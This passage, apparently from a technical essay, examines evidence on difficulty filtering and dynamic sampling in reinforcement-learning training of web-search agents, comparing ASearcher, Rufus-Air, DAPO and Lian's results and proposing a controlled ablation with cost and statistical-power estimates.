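ASearcher comes closer to testing a selection rule. Gao and colleagues included easier questions in the first stage of training their largest agent, then used only questions that need at least 5 tool calls in the second. The scores below are averages over four attempts, and the starting scores are the final scores minus the reported total gains. Frames is a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several sources.

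| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 43.7 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 28.7 | 42.1 | 51.1 |
| Frames | About 59 | 70.9 | 74.5 |

The second stage accounts for about 40% of the total gain on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, and about a quarter on Frames. Some of this may come from longer training rather than from the change of questions. Separating the two effects would require a control run that keeps training on the first-stage questions for just as long. The gain on GAIA is also only about six of the 103 questions used.

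When Gao and colleagues forced the trained agent to take a minimum number of turns, its average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose as they raised the minimum. Training on questions that need at least 5 tool calls rewards longer searches, so the stricter selection in the second stage may have helped partly by making the agent more persistent. That benefit would come from selection, but it would have little to do with avoiding uniform groups.

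Changes outside training can produce gains of a similar size. ASearcher normally summarizes web pages itself. When Gao and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, for the summaries instead, the score on xbench-DeepSearch rose from 51.1 to 56.4 with no further training, which is more than half of what the second stage added. WebSailor uses a separate 72-billion-parameter model for its summaries, so we could learn very little about their filters by comparing its scores with ASearcher's.

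Rufus-Air's search stage has a cleaner before-and-after comparison because both checkpoints were tested with the same setup. Scores rose from 34.2% to 37.2% on BrowseComp, from 48.6% to 54.0% on Seal-0 (questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results), and from 47.7% to 51.1% on HLE-Verified (a checked subset of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam). The comparison includes no run on unfiltered questions, so it can't separate the effect of filtering from that of the rest of the stage.

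Part of the Seal-0 gain also disappeared after the search stage, when Chang and colleagues trained the model on ordinary chat prompts to improve its writing and helpfulness. Its Seal-0 score fell 2.6 points to 51.4%, while its scores on BrowseComp and HLE-Verified barely changed. Since the Seal-0 score can drop this much during a stage with no search training, a filter would need a fairly large effect to be noticeable on that benchmark.

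Chang and colleagues still list difficulty filtering among the main findings of their recipe. They say that in an earlier stage, on reasoning problems, the gains depended more on the quality of the filtering than on the details of the training objective. They also acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). Their experience is a good reason to try a filter, but a developer can't use it to predict how many points the filter will add.

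The WebSailor and ASearcher scores are from 2025 and are useful here only for comparisons within each project. Newer models score far higher. For example, Chang and colleagues list a developer-reported 63.8% on BrowseComp for Qwen3.5.

### Dynamic sampling switched on and off

The best-known evidence for dynamic sampling comes from *DAPO*, which adds its changes to GRPO one at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30% accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Changes to the treatment of overlong answers, the limits on each update and the weight of each token raised accuracy to 42%. Adding dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain in the sequence.

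The 8 points equal 2.4 problems. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces random variation from individual answers but not from the training run. The order in which the changes were added also matters. One of the earlier changes keeps the model's answers varied, and *DAPO* reports that without it the answers in some groups become nearly identical. If dynamic sampling had been added first, the share of uniform groups would therefore have been different, and its measured contribution might have been larger or smaller.

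*DAPO* also reports that dynamic sampling shortened the training time needed to reach the same accuracy. Each update required more sampling, but the model needed fewer updates.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found the opposite. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using groups of eight responses, on the Countdown Game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After accuracy peaked around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. Dynamic sampling also added more than 25% to the computation time of each step, so its results would be even worse in a comparison at equal time.

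Lian's explanation is that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a question and leave only wrong ones. A wrong response that is slightly better than the others then gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

DAPO keeps or drops whole groups of responses, so it doesn't delete only the correct ones. If 6 of 8 responses are correct, DAPO keeps all eight, and the usual formula gives each correct response an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If the six correct responses were deleted, the two wrong ones would both have an advantage of zero under rewards of 0 and 1. If the reward also had a format component, as Lian's does, the better-formatted wrong answer could get +1 and the other −1. That would reinforce a wrong answer, but only in a program that deleted correct responses from mixed groups. Elsewhere, Lian describes the method as drawing more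 samples when a group is uniform, which wouldn't delete correct responses either.

Lian's other evidence is that dynamic sampling raised the surrogate objective, the quantity each update tries to increase, without raising accuracy. This isn't surprising, because uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, add zeros to the average, and removing them changes the average even if the model stays the same.

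The slower improvement could still be real, even though the explanation fails. Once the model solves most questions, dynamic sampling fills each batch with the few that still produce mixed groups. Training on those questions may make the model worse at ones it had already learned, and DAPO has no KL penalty to limit how far the model changes. Lian's mathematical illustration captures this risk because all its questions share one adjustable parameter, so an update that helps with one question can hurt performance on the others. Counting how many previously solved questions the model later fails would test this possibility.

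The two experiments also differ in almost every other way. *DAPO* trained a model about 20 times larger on varied competition problems, with 512 questions per batch and 16 responses per question. A small model practicing one kind of puzzle may run out of useful questions much sooner. Web agents train on varied questions, so *DAPO* is the closer comparison in that respect. But neither experiment includes slow tools, noisy judges or answers the model can find by searching its memory.

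Selecting harder examples can also help on some tests and hurt on others. In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the length of a teacher model's response to measure difficulty in supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and science. Selecting long responses worked better than selecting by difficulty labels, but relying on length alone lowered performance on relatively elementary benchmarks. They therefore kept all of the longest quarter of responses and smaller shares of the medium-length ones. The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to test web agents on both easy and hard questions after training with strict filtering.

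### Which cost should be equal?

Whether dynamic sampling appears to help can depend on what the developer holds constant when comparing training runs. Comparing runs after the same number of updates leaves out the computation used for the extra sampling.

In the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues sampled 1,024 questions, with 16 responses each, to fill a batch of 256 questions. An unfiltered run with the same batch size would have needed only a quarter as many rollouts per batch. If the results were plotted against the number of updates, the two runs would appear to use the same amount of compute.

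The table uses the earlier web-agent example of a batch of 64 groups, of which 62.5% are mixed. It shows how many different mixed groups each method learns from under three budgets: 100 updates, 6,400 groups of rollouts, or the time needed for 100 rounds of rollouts. It excludes the time spent updating the weights and assumes that extra parallel rollouts don't slow the search servers.

| Treatment of uniform groups | 100 updates | 6,400 groups of rollouts | 100 rounds of waiting |
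|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Fill their places with copies | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Refill in full rounds, discarding any surplus | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Start about 102 groups at once and keep the mixed ones | 6,400 | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Refilling in full rounds looks best when methods are compared after the same number of updates, but worst after the same number of rollouts or the same amount of time. Starting extra groups at once has no advantage at equal rollouts but a large one at equal time. A developer who pays for every search should care most about the comparison at equal rollouts, while one with a cheap internal search engine and expensive idle hardware should care most about the comparison at equal time.

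Training on more mixed groups doesn't necessarily give higher accuracy. With 6,400 groups of rollouts, dropping uniform groups allows 100 updates from 40 groups each, while refilling in full rounds allows 50 updates from 64 groups each. Fewer, less noisy updates might work better or worse, and only an experiment can show which.

Filtering before training also raises the question of whether to count the rollouts used to test the candidates. Rufus-Air's difficulty test used about 220,000 rollouts, and its training used 20,500. With the same total, an unfiltered run could train for about 470 steps instead of 40. At 32 questions per step, it would use about 15,000 questions, well within the pool of 27,500.

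If ten runs shared the filtered set, the test would take 22,000 rollouts per run, and the fair comparison would be with an unfiltered run of about 83 steps. A useful report would give all three rollout counts, with testing listed separately.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

To find out what each choice contributes, a developer could start every run from the same checkpoint and keep the tools, judge and reward the same. Rufus-Air's 36,614 candidates would be a suitable pool. From it, the developer could draw six training sets of 2,200 questions each:

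| | No difficulty limit | 1 to 7 of 8 correct | 1 to 3 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a closed-book filter | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| With a closed-book filter | Set D | Set E | Set F |

Comparing A with B would show the benefit of removing questions that rarely give a signal, and comparing B with C would show the benefit of a harder set. Published recipes with a strict difficulty band combine these effects. Without equal sizes, a run on a small filtered set might repeat questions that a run on the full pool would see only once.

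The closed-book filter needs to be tested both with and without a difficulty limit. A model that reliably remembers an answer will usually also be right when it has tools, so an upper limit on the pass rate already removes many remembered questions. The filter might therefore have a large effect between A and D but almost none between C and F.

Uniform groups need a separate comparison on sets A and F. The developer could leave them in the batch, drop them, or replace them with copies of the remaining groups or with new questions. Comparing dropping with copying would isolate the effect of duplication, because both methods learn from the same rollouts and have the same expected gradient. Both should also make the same number of weight updates per batch. For example, if 80 of 128 groups remain after dropping, the program could divide them into four mini-batches of 20 to keep the number of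 mini-batches from falling.

Duplication should matter far more on set A, where close to half the groups could be uniform, than on set F. For a question with a pass rate of 0.25, only 1% of groups of 16 are uniform, so duplication has almost nothing to replace. The benefits of filtering and dynamic sampling therefore overlap, and adding their separately measured gains would overstate their combined effect.

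The experiment would have 12 conditions: all six sets with uniform groups left in, plus sets A and F under each of the three other treatments. Running each condition three times, with each run as long as Rufus-Air's, would take about 740,000 rollouts. At 15 searches per rollout and the $2 per 1,000 searches that Chang and colleagues list, the search fees would be about $22,000. Refilling, testing the candidates, hardware and judging would cost extra.

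Three runs per condition may be barely enough to detect a filter's effect. With one attempt at each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the difference between two scores near 36% has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their errors are independent. Averaging three runs per condition reduces this to about 1.1, not counting variation between training runs. Rufus-Air's entire search stage gained 3.0 points on BrowseComp, so a filter responsible for half of that would still be hard to detect. Chang and colleagues put the cost of one pass over the benchmark at a few hundred dollars, so repeated testing is affordable compared with training.

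BrowseComp alone would be a poor test of the closed-book filter. Some models can answer many of its questions from memory, so an agent that learns to rely less on memory could score lower there and still be better at research. A better test would add questions about obscure recent facts, which the agent can't answer from memory. It would also add simple factual questions and count the agent's tool calls on them to detect needless searching.

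The developer should measure accuracy on held-out questions throughout training, because *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often has little correlation with validation accuracy. Deciding before training starts which checkpoint to report would prevent the developer from picking the luckiest score for each condition.
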